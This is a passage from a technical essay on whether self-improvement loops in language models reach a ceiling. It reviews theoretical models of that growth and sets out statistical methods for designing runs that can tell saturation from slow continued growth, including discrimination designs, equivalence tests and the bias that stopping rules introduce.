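Sun and colleagues used a similar gap to derive the whole growth curve. They measure uncertainty instead of accuracy, using the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. U_s is the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers, and U_v is that of the answers it selects from 16 attempts. Lower values are better, and the gap is G = U_s − U_v. The model assumes that a driving force E, which depends on the gap, reduces both:

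dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

The bounded exponential follows in four steps:

1. Assume that α is larger than β, so ordinary answers improve faster than selected ones, and that E is a linear function of the gap, E = kG − b.
2. Subtract the second equation from the first, which gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b).
3. Solve for the gap: G = b/k + δ exp(−k(α − β)t), where δ is the initial gap minus b/k.
4. Put this back into the equation for U_s and integrate: U_s = U_∞ + [αδ/(α − β)] exp(−k(α − β)t).

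The final uncertainty, U_∞, equals the starting value minus αδ/(α − β). For example, if b = 0, α = 3, β = 1 and the initial gap is 0.4, ordinary answers improve by 0.6 and selected ones by 0.2, which closes the gap.

The limit therefore comes from the assumption that α is larger than β. If β were 2.5, the total improvement would be 2.4 instead of 0.6. If β were equal to α, the gap would never close, and improvement would continue at a constant rate until uncertainty reached zero. The linear form of E affects only the shape of the curve. If E were proportional to G², the model would approach the same limit much more slowly, along a power law.

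Sun and colleagues fitted the exponential to ten epochs of training. For Phi-4-mini, a small language model, R² was above 0.9 on both maths datasets with both methods of judging answers. As with the SCOPE scores, a high R² is weak support for any particular curve, and Sun and colleagues did not compare the exponential with a logarithmic curve or a power law. They also plotted how fast the gap closed against the size of the gap and found a nearly straight line. This tests the linear assumption more directly, although a gentle curve can also look straight over a short range.

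Uncertainty is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy. The two were strongly related in most experiments, but not for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, where accuracy eventually fell while uncertainty kept improving. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may have been training on confident wrong answers. Uncertainty can therefore approach a limit smoothly while accuracy falls.

### Self-play as imitation

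In SPIF, whose scores levelled off after three of six rounds, the model learns to prefer reference answers to its own earlier ones. Li and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One looks for a reward r that rates the reference answers above the model's, and the other changes the model, π, to earn more of that reward:

max over r, min over π: E_ref[r] − E_π[r] − ψ(r)

E_ref[r] and E_π[r] are the average rewards of the reference answers and the model's answers, and ψ(r) is a penalty that keeps the reward from growing too large. The game reaches equilibrium when the model gives the same answers as the reference data, with the same probabilities, because any reward function then has the same average on both.

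Li and colleagues prove that, after K rounds, the distance from the game's equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/√K, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. They prove a faster rate for SPIN, an earlier algorithm. Each round reduces the statistical distance between the model and the reference data to at most 1 − 1/β of its previous value, where β is a training constant of at least 1. If β is 2, the distance at least halves every round.

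These proofs assume the model can reproduce the reference answers exactly. The 1/√K result applies to an average of the models from all rounds, whereas researchers test only the last one. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

More importantly, the theory concerns how closely the model's answers match the reference answers, not how well it scores on tests. The reference answers in SPIF were chat responses, but the tests measured knowledge and common sense. Some reference answers may even be worse than the model's own, so perfect imitation could lower a score. The theory gives a good reason to expect a limit, but no way to calculate the score at which it occurs. Researchers could check whether imitation explains a particular plateau by training a classifier to distinguish the model's answers from the reference answers. If the classifier could still tell them apart at the plateau,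 the model would have stopped improving before it fully matched the reference answers.

### Learnability when a system can change itself

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when a system that modifies itself can still learn reliably from limited data. They use the standard definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A family of predictors is PAC learnable if some finite number of random examples is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor nearly as good as the family's best, whatever the distribution of the data.

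Their main theorem is that the family of all predictors a system could reach by modifying itself is learnable if and only if the family's capacity is finite. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

For example, a system might classify points on a line by the sign of a polynomial and raise its degree whenever it expects a benefit. A polynomial of degree d gives a VC dimension of d + 1. The family stays learnable if the degree is capped, but without a cap, no number of examples is enough for every distribution, even if each increase seemed useful at the time.

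The theorem assumes that all examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the system changes one aspect of itself at a time, and only after proving that the change brings an immediate benefit by the system's own measure. It ignores computing time. A loop that writes its own training tasks breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution, because the tasks change with the model.

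Wang and colleagues also propose a rule for accepting changes. A change must keep the system within a family of capacity K, chosen in advance, and must reduce the error on validation data by at least 2ε_V + τ. Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε_V allows for chance error:

ε_V ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ))/n)

In this formula, n is the number of validation examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The approximation leaves out a constant factor. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. A system with a 40% error rate whose family allows 10% at best could therefore make at most 30 changes that each reduce the error by 1 percentage point.

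This limits the number of accepted changes, but only because the rule imposes a cap and a minimum gain. The rule is far too strict to accept the late gains in most runs. With K at 100 and 10,000 validation examples, ε_V is about 10 points, so a change would have to show a gain of more than 20 points. Lowering that threshold to half a point would take roughly 16 million examples.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every distribution, so a system with unlimited capacity may still keep improving on the data it encounters. A system with capped capacity may also improve for a very long time. The theorem therefore does not predict saturation, but it does help in judging whether a rising benchmark score will carry over to new data.

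### Ceilings that move with the loop

A loop that improves its judge, tasks or data could raise the ceiling that fixed ones would impose. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a larger judge usually widened the gap for the same generator. Combining judging methods also widened it. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, each of three methods alone gave a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, while keeping only answers that passed all three gave 3.7.

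*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) supports this with a theorem. A sufficiently reliable judge can make the expected gain positive however noisy the model's own answers are, provided each training step is small enough. But the total gain may still be finite, as with the halving gains in the first section.

Formal proof checkers are the most reliable judges available. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that a loop with such a checker can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. The loop may still stop finding real improvements. The SGS loop, for example, slowed down even though Lean checked every proof.

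A better judge can also improve the model itself. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) first trained a judge, then froze it and trained a generator to revise its answers using the judge's feedback. The generator's first attempts improved too, even without the judge. Because the judge was frozen while the generator trained, the result does not show that the two could keep improving each other.

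*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a method that trains the model and its judge together. The judge learns from questions on which the model's answers mostly agree, then filters the model's answers to harder questions. The paper still attributes the final ceiling to the original model, because a weak model gives too few reliable answers for the judge to learn from. Improving one part of a loop may make another part the bottleneck.

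The supply of tasks can be that bottleneck. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), a model writes small simulations of cause and effect, which provide its training questions. A weak model may write valid but repetitive simulations, so the paper suggests adding some from outside sources. It tested only one round of self-improvement and calls the location of any plateau "an empirical property of the training setting".

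### Friction in AI research

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a broader argument about diminishing returns in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from 2026. His subject is the use of AI to develop better AI across the whole industry. Rapid recursive self-improvement, he says, requires a loop that needs no outside help, produces larger gains each time and loses no efficiency along the way. He expects three kinds of friction to prevent this:

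- AI agents are good at optimizing a single measure, but building a leading model means balancing many measures at once.
- Additional agents working in parallel contribute less and less, because they have similar ideas and depend on a few people for direction.
- People and organizations will continue to decide who gets expensive computing resources.

For the second point, Lambert refers to Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a job runs when many workers share part of it:

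speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. If p is 90%, ten agents make the work 5.3 times as fast and 100 agents make it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast.

This ceiling limits the speed of research, not how good AI systems can become. Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential", and linear growth doesn't level off. His argument is therefore evidence against accelerating progress, but it gives little help in judging whether a particular run has a ceiling. He supports it mainly with experience and analogies, such as earlier efforts to automate model design, rather than with measurements of the frictions.

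One reader replied to the essay that new models will create much better training data, especially in mathematics, where the supply of useful problems is almost unlimited. This is a fair answer to worries about data, but it doesn't address the choice of research directions or competition for computing resources. A more direct reply is that p can change. If AI systems took over half the work that still requires people, p would rise to 95% and the maximum speed-up would double to 20. Lambert doubts that they will soon take over that kind of judgement, so the disagreement is largely about which parts of research AI can learn to do.

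### Relaxing a suspected bottleneck

A theory is testable when it specifies which part of the loop sets the ceiling. Improving that part should raise the plateau by an amount researchers can calculate beforehand. If growth is slow for some other reason, the same change should not produce that increase.

In the invented example of a model that judges its own answers, the plateau should rise from 80% to 90% if the model's judgement is replaced with one that favours the correct answer on 90% of questions. In the solver–verifier model, reducing the initial uncertainty of the selected answers by x should reduce the final uncertainty of ordinary answers by αx/(α − β), if nothing else changes.

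The size of the effect matters because a better judge could also speed up a loop that has no ceiling. A convincing test would have these steps:

1. Run the original loop until it levels off, and measure the suspected bottleneck separately from the score.
2. Calculate the new plateau before making the change.
3. Run the changed loop from the original model until it also levels off.
4. Spend the same additional compute on a different part of the loop in a comparison run.

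Restarting from the original model matters because a long run can erase what the improved part needs. In the invented example, ten rounds reduce the odds of a correct answer on the misjudged questions to about 1 in 1,000. A better judge would take ten more rounds just to bring the odds back to even.

Sun and colleagues carried out part of such a test. They replaced some of the model's selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Their theory predicts that the replacement will help if it improves the quality of the selected answers and hurt if it lowers that quality. The table gives accuracy on the training questions, averaged over three schedules for adding the outside answers.

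| Model and dataset | Self-improvement alone | With outside answers | Difference (points) | Initial change in accuracy of selected answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 45.1% | 46.2% | +1.2 | +5.9 |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 88.5% | 88.6% | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 49.2% | 52.5% | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 87.9% | −0.8 | −1.6 |

The predicted direction was right in all four cases, although both GSM8K differences are close to the reported variation between runs. The final gain for each point of initial improvement in the selected answers was 0.2 points for Phi-4-mini on MATH, but about 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B. The theory allows this ratio to differ between models, but Sun and colleagues did not use their fitted constants to predict it.

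The theory also predicts that the timing of the outside answers will make little difference. This held fairly well for Phi-4-mini, but on MATH, Llama-3.2-3B scored 53.5% when it received them all in the first epoch and 51.3% when it received them in the eighth.

The experiment also changed the judge and the source of the answers at the same time. DeepSeek-V3's answers may have helped because they contained solutions that the smaller model could not have written, in which case the smaller model was learning from a stronger model rather than benefiting from better judgement. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to choose among the smaller model's own answers would have isolated the effect of the judge.

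Other studies have changed a suspected bottleneck without predicting a specific new plateau. *SWE-growth* used ten times as many source tasks, but the resulting rise was close to the noise. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, the Mirror Loop study had language models criticize and revise their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in round 3 raised it again. This suggests that the lack of outside feedback was the bottleneck, although revisions that change more of the text aren't necessarily better.

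*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) compares an easy and a hard problem set in four repeats of a two-round loop. In the second round, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 1.9 points on the easy set and 2.8 points on the hard one. The paper attributes the difference to the easy set having little room left for improvement. But the easy-set average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the 0.9-point difference between the sets. The sets also differ in other ways, so a better test would add harder problems to the easy set partway through a run and check whether growth resumes.

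## How many rounds, repeats and test items are needed

Changing a suspected bottleneck is informative only if the runs before and after the change are long enough to show where each levels off. Researchers can estimate the necessary length before they start. In a 1991 note in *Ecology*, Gerrodette remarked that people rarely calculate the chance of detecting a trend, and that even rough estimates would show that many proposed studies are too weak to detect one.

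### The distance that remains after refitting

For runs that flatten, the calculation has to compare two curves instead of looking for a trend. The statisticians Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a method for this in 1975, which Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, restate and extend:

1. Take one curve as true and write down its scores for every planned round.
2. Choose the constants of the rival curve so that it matches those scores as closely as possible.
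3. Add up the squares of the gaps that remain.
4. Compare the total with the measurement error.

If f(t) is the true curve and the rival is logarithmic, the remaining squared distance is

Δ = min over a, b of Σ [f(t) − a − b ln(1 + t)]²

With m independent runs and an error of σ in each score, the two curves are

√(mΔ)/σ

standard errors apart. The refitting in step 2 matters because analysts will always adjust the rival to the data they have.

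The example uses y = 46.05 − 8.35 exp(−0.33t), which is close to the bounded curve fitted to the six-round SCOPE run. The table compares it with logarithmic curves refitted to runs of 6 and 20 rounds.

| Round | True curve | Logarithmic, refitted to rounds 0–6 | Logarithmic, refitted to rounds 0–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
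| 6 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| 10 | 45.7 | – | 45.3 |
| 15 | 46.0 | – | 46.3 |
| 20 | 46.0 | – | 47.0 |

Over six rounds, the refitted rival curve stays within 0.2 points of the true curve, and Δ is only 0.07. Over 20 rounds, it cannot curve enough to match. It starts more than a point too high, is 0.8 points too low around round 6, and ends 0.9 points too high. Δ is 1.7 after 12 rounds and 8.3 after 20.

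Three standard errors is a reasonable target. At that distance, a test that wrongly rejects the logarithmic curve 5% of the time would correctly reject it about 91% of the time, if the analyst knows the shape of the true curve and the size of the error. One run reaches the target after about 13 rounds if each score has an error of 0.5 points, or about 21 rounds if the error is 1 point.

### Extra rounds against extra repeats

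A researcher could also average many short runs. The table gives the number of runs needed to reach three standard errors, rounded to whole runs.

| Rounds per run | Δ | Runs needed, error of 0.5 points | Runs needed, error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 44 | 174 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 30 | 121 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 3 | 12 |
| 13 | 2.3 | 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 4.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 21 | 9.3 | 1 | 1 |

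Doubling the number of runs doubles the total squared distance between the two curves. Lengthening each run from 6 to 12 rounds multiplies it by about 22, because the curves differ mostly in the later rounds.

Studies that follow people over time show a milder version of the same effect. According to *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, lengthening a study typically helps more than adding measurements within the same period. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* estimates that a study scanning each person three times needs an average of 154 people to detect a fairly strong correlation with brain change if the scans span two years, 60 if they span four and 43 if they span six.

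Results from long runs also depend less on the exact formulas for the curves. Thirty runs of six rounds could in principle distinguish the two curves, but the largest gap between them would be a fifth of a point, in round 1. A model that learned an answer format in that round could easily shift its score by more than that, and the analyst would mistake the shift for evidence about a ceiling. In a 20-round run, the gaps are about a point and are spread over the whole run.

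### Errors that later rounds inherit

The table assumes that chance errors in different rounds are independent. This is plausible for errors in scoring, but less so for errors in training, since later versions can inherit them.

At the opposite extreme, scoring is perfect but each round adds a random error of 0.5 points that all later versions inherit. The best test then compares the gains from round to round. A single 20-round run separates the two curves by only 1.6 standard errors, and a run of any length would stay below about 2.2. Late in the run, the inherited errors change the score more than the slow rise of a logarithmic curve does, so further rounds do almost nothing to help distinguish the curves. Four 20-round runs would reach the target.

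Real loops probably fall between these extremes. Schröder's loop retrains the original model in every round, which should erase some errors, but the new model still learns from programs that earlier versions wrote. Zeng and colleagues found that their repeated runs diverged over time.

Repeats are also the only way to measure σ, which the calculation treats as known and which strongly affects the answer. The scores of Schröder's repeats had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If every score had an independent error of that size, separating the curves in the example would take about six runs of 20 rounds. It is therefore sensible to do a few short repeats first, to estimate the error and how much of it carries over, and then choose the length of the main runs.

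### Other pairs of curves

Thirteen and 21 rounds are not general minimums. They belong to one bounded curve and one rival, and modest changes to either alter them a great deal:

| True curve | Rival | Δ after 20 rounds | Separation at an error of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded exponential, rate 0.33 | Logarithmic | 8.3 | 5.8 standard errors |
| Bounded exponential, rate 0.16 | Logarithmic | 1.1 | 2.1 |
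| Logarithmic | Bounded exponential | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Power law with a ceiling near 80 | Logarithmic | 0.4 | 1.2 |

In the second row, the run approaches the same ceiling about half as fast, and 20 rounds are no longer enough. The number of rounds needed therefore depends on the rate, which a researcher must guess before running the loop. The calculated designs are "local", meaning they are best only for the assumed constants. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) develops versions that allow for a range of constants, either by averaging over them or by guarding against the worst case. For a self-improvement run, the simplest safeguard is to repeat the calculation with the slowest plausible rate and plan for that.

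The third row reverses the roles, taking the logarithmic curve fitted to the SCOPE scores as the truth and fitting a bounded exponential to it. The bounded exponential has an extra constant and fits the curve well, with a ceiling of about 49.3, barely above the score in round 20. For this pair, ruling out a bounded-exponential ceiling therefore takes a longer run than ruling out logarithmic growth.

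Harman and Müller (2020), in *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets*, object that designs of this type require researchers to assume which model is true, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. They propose a criterion that treats both models alike. A cruder solution is to do the calculation twice, assuming each model is true in turn, and plan for the harder case.

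The last row uses the power law that fitted the first six SCOPE scores almost as well as the other curves did. About six runs of 20 rounds would distinguish it from the logarithmic curve if the errors were independent. A power law with a higher ceiling could require more runs, so researchers can only design an experiment to distinguish unlimited growth from ceilings they have specified.

Mélykúti, August and colleagues (2010) point out in *Discriminating between rival biochemical network models* that data can refute a model but never prove it. They recommend designing each new experiment so that the predictions of the models not yet refuted differ as much as possible. Running longer is one way to do that, but their own methods instead change the system's starting state, input or structure. In a self-improvement loop, the equivalent is changing the judge or the supply of tasks.

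### Which rounds to evaluate

A loop has to run every round, but researchers can test the versions from only some of them. The table compares ways of choosing which rounds to test, using the same pair of curves as the first example.

| Evaluations | Number of scores | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Every round from 0 to 6 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Rounds 0, 3, 7, 10, 13, 17, 20 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Rounds 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 20 | 7 | 3.2 |
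| Round 0 once, round 6 four times, round 20 twice | 7 | 6.0 |
| Every round from 0 to 20 | 21 | 8.3 |
| Round 0 four times, round 6 ten times, round 20 seven times | 21 | 18.3 |

Seven scores spread over 20 rounds carry more than 40 times as much information about this pair of curves as seven scores from the first six rounds. Spacing the scores evenly works about as well as doubling the interval between them each time.

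Concentrating the scores on three rounds works best. Dette and Titoff show that the best design needs no more than three measurement points for a rival of this simple kind with two constants. The useful points are where the refitted rival has its largest errors, here the start, the middle and the end. *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models* (2012) gives a similar example with 48 observations. The usual design puts 12 at each of four evenly spaced points, while the optimal one puts 8 at each end and 16 at each of two points in between.

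A three-round design is too fragile for a self-improvement run. A bounded exponential has three constants, so it can pass exactly through three scores, leaving no extra score to show if both curves are wrong. A collapse between rounds 6 and 20 could go unnoticed. Testing the same version ten times reduces only the scoring error, because all ten scores share whatever luck that version had in training.

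A practical compromise is to test all or most of the versions once and run any extra evaluations on those where the curves differ most. Researchers who save every version can do this after the run has finished. Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung (2011), in *Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation*, used this kind of adaptive method to distinguish power-law from exponential forgetting. At each stage, it used the results so far to choose the time intervals that would best separate the two curves.

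### When more test items stop helping

A score's error has one part that shrinks as the test gets longer and another that doesn't. Some of the first part is harmless here. For example, if the test happens to be easy, all the scores are too high by a similar amount, and refitting absorbs the shift.

When each round is scored on the same questions, the part of the error that varies from round to round is about the standard error of one score divided by √2, according to Wang's rule of thumb. The table shows this part for scores near 50%, along with the total error when training adds an independent error of 1 point.

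| Questions | Test error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,250 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 1.03 |

Increasing the number of questions from 250 to 1,250 cuts the total error by more than 40%, but increasing it from 5,000 to 20,000 cuts the error by only 8%. Once the test error is half the training error, it adds just 12% to the total, and the money is usually better spent on another run.

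The best number of questions also depends on prices. For a fixed budget, the error of the average is smallest when

n = √[(c_round/c_item) × (v_item/v_round)]

where c_round is the cost of training one round and c_item the cost of answering and grading one question. v_item is the error variance that a single question would contribute, and v_round is the variance from training. In the table's example, v_item is 1,250 and v_round is 1. If training a round cost as much as answering 20,000 questions, the best test would have 5,000. If it cost as much as 800, the best test would have 1,000.

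The choice between more rounds and more repeats can also depend on how much compute later rounds take. Kwan and colleagues trained for the same number of steps in every round, on six H100 GPUs. If every round took the same amount of compute, one 13-round run would take a little over twice as much as their six-round run, and 30 six-round runs would take 30 times as much.

Now suppose that every round costs twice as much as the last. Thirteen rounds then cost 8,191 times as much as the first round, while 30 runs of six rounds cost 1,890 times as much. The short runs are cheaper, but any conclusion from them would depend on differences of a fifth of a point. When costs grow this quickly, it may be impossible to separate the two curves convincingly at an affordable price, and researchers should say so before they start.

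### Showing that growth is negligible

Developers often need to know only whether the loop is still gaining enough to justify more compute, not whether a ceiling exists. Studies tend to answer this by reporting that the last rounds brought no significant gain.

Finding no significant gain is not evidence of a plateau. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a non-significant result may mean there is no meaningful difference, or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. Worse measurement therefore makes a finding of "no significant gain" more likely.

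An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that matters, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large or larger. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen bounds.

Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, applied this to changes over time. They proposed treating a population as stable if it would take at least 20 years to double or halve, which corresponds to a slope between −0.0346 and 0.0346 per year on a logarithmic scale. They found significant evidence of no trend in only one of the four amphibian populations they examined.

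For a self-improvement run, the natural slope is the gain per doubling of compute. Only the upper bound is needed to claim that growth has become negligible, since a falling score doesn't count against that claim. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation experiment, calls this one-sided version an inferiority test. In the invented cases below, the smallest gain that matters is 1 point per doubling.

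| Measured gain per doubling | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.4 to 1.8 | Inconclusive |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 to 0.9 | Growth is negligible |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.9 | The score is still growing, but too slowly to matter |
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 to 2.5 | Growth is large enough to matter |

The first two runs have the same measured gain, and it is not significant in either, but only the more precise measurement supports a plateau. The third run has a significant gain and still passes the test. *A statistical test to show negligible trend: Reply* (2008) discusses the reverse test that other ecologists suggested, a test of whether a trend is large enough to be meaningful. The fourth run would pass the reverse test.

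The extended SCOPE run gained 1.7 points as the number of rounds doubled from 3 to 6. If each score had an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the 90% interval for that gain would run from 0.5 to 2.9 points. That would establish growth, but not whether the growth is above or below 1 point per doubling.

The bound depends on what a gain is worth. If another doubling costs $50,000 and a developer would pay that for 2 points but not for 1, the bound lies between 1 and 2. Tomek and colleagues accept that people will choose different bounds, and ask them to state and justify theirs. Where no practical standard exists, a fallback from the brain-stimulation study is the effect that the original experiment had only a 33% chance of detecting.

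The test also gives a required length. Suppose that growth really has stopped and that a researcher wants a 90% chance of showing it. The number of doublings after the score flattens must then be about

d = 2.9 × (error of the difference between the first and last scores)/(smallest gain that matters)

If each score has an error of 0.5 points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.7 points. A bound of 1 point then requires about two doublings, so a run that flattened at round 6 would have to continue to about round 25. A bound of half a point requires about four doublings and more than 100 rounds. Averaging several scores near each end would reduce the number of rounds needed.

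The analysis also needs to account for dependence between rounds. Dixon and Pechmann's program, *SAS program code to estimate regression slopes and then test equivalence*, allows each year's error to resemble the previous year's. The R function *Test of negligible trend* tests the average slope from a model that can include several series, so it suits repeated runs.

Passing the test establishes that further rounds aren't worth running by the researcher's stated standard. Slow logarithmic growth would also pass, so the result doesn't establish a ceiling.

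### How stopping rules create plateaus

The length of a run also must not depend on its scores. Suppose a loop gains 0.5 points every round. Each measured gain has an independent random error of 0.7 points, and the researchers stop after the first round in which the score doesn't rise.

A measured gain is zero or negative about 24% of the time, so the average run lasts about four rounds, and 81% of runs have stopped by round 6. Every stopped run ends on a measured gain of zero or less. These final gains average −0.4 points, although the true gain is +0.5. A reader who collected these runs from the literature would conclude that these loops saturate within a few rounds.

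Waiting for two low-gain rounds in a row before stopping is better. The average run would then last about 22 rounds. But the last two gains would still be unusually low, because the researchers stopped when they saw two low gains.

Stopping when scores level off can still be a sensible way to train a model. The separate development set in *SWE-growth* protects the test scores from luck in the development questions, but not from a round of training that happened to go badly, which would lower both development and test scores.

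Fixing the number of rounds in advance removes this bias. In the example, runs of exactly 12 rounds would have an average last gain of 0.5 points, whatever the earlier gains were. Some would still end on a flat step, but no more often than expected by chance.

If running to a fixed length takes too much compute, researchers can start a test when the score stops rising instead of ending the run. They continue for a number of rounds chosen beforehand and judge the plateau only by how the score changes over those rounds. They should rescore the version they start the test from, because its first score was probably too low and would make the later gain look too large.

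The opposite rule, extending only the runs that still look promising, biases the results towards continued growth, because runs that rose by luck are more likely to get extra rounds, while those that stalled by luck stay short. Choosing which runs to extend at random, or before seeing their scores, avoids this bias.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers make many other choices that could depend on the scores, such as which early rounds to leave out of a fit and which information criterion to report. A study that means to tell saturation from slow growth should therefore record these decisions before the main runs begin:

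1. The score, the test questions and the horizontal axis.
2. The competing curves, with the slowest rate of approach and the highest ceiling that the study is meant to detect.
3. The error of a score, estimated from pilot repeats, and how much of it carries over between rounds.
4. The number of runs, the final round and the rounds to be evaluated.
5. The rounds to be held back for testing forecasts, and any early rounds to be left out of the fit.
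6. The smallest gain per doubling that matters.
7. The treatment of runs that crash or collapse.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the equivalence bounds beforehand. In the table of invented cases, the second run counts as a plateau with a bound of 1 point but not with a bound of 0.7, so a researcher who chose the bound afterwards could get either answer.

Leaving collapsed runs out makes the loop look more reliable than it is, while averaging them in can make a set of otherwise growing runs look flat. Reporting how many runs collapsed, and fitting curves only to the rest, separates the collapse rate from the growth trend of the other runs.

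The plan should also allow for an inconclusive result. If the pilot repeats underestimated the error, the planned runs may not show which curve fits better. The researchers can then add new runs of the same length, but the analysis that includes them should account for the earlier look at the data. Adding runs until one curve fits clearly better would bring back the bias that the fixed length was meant to remove.
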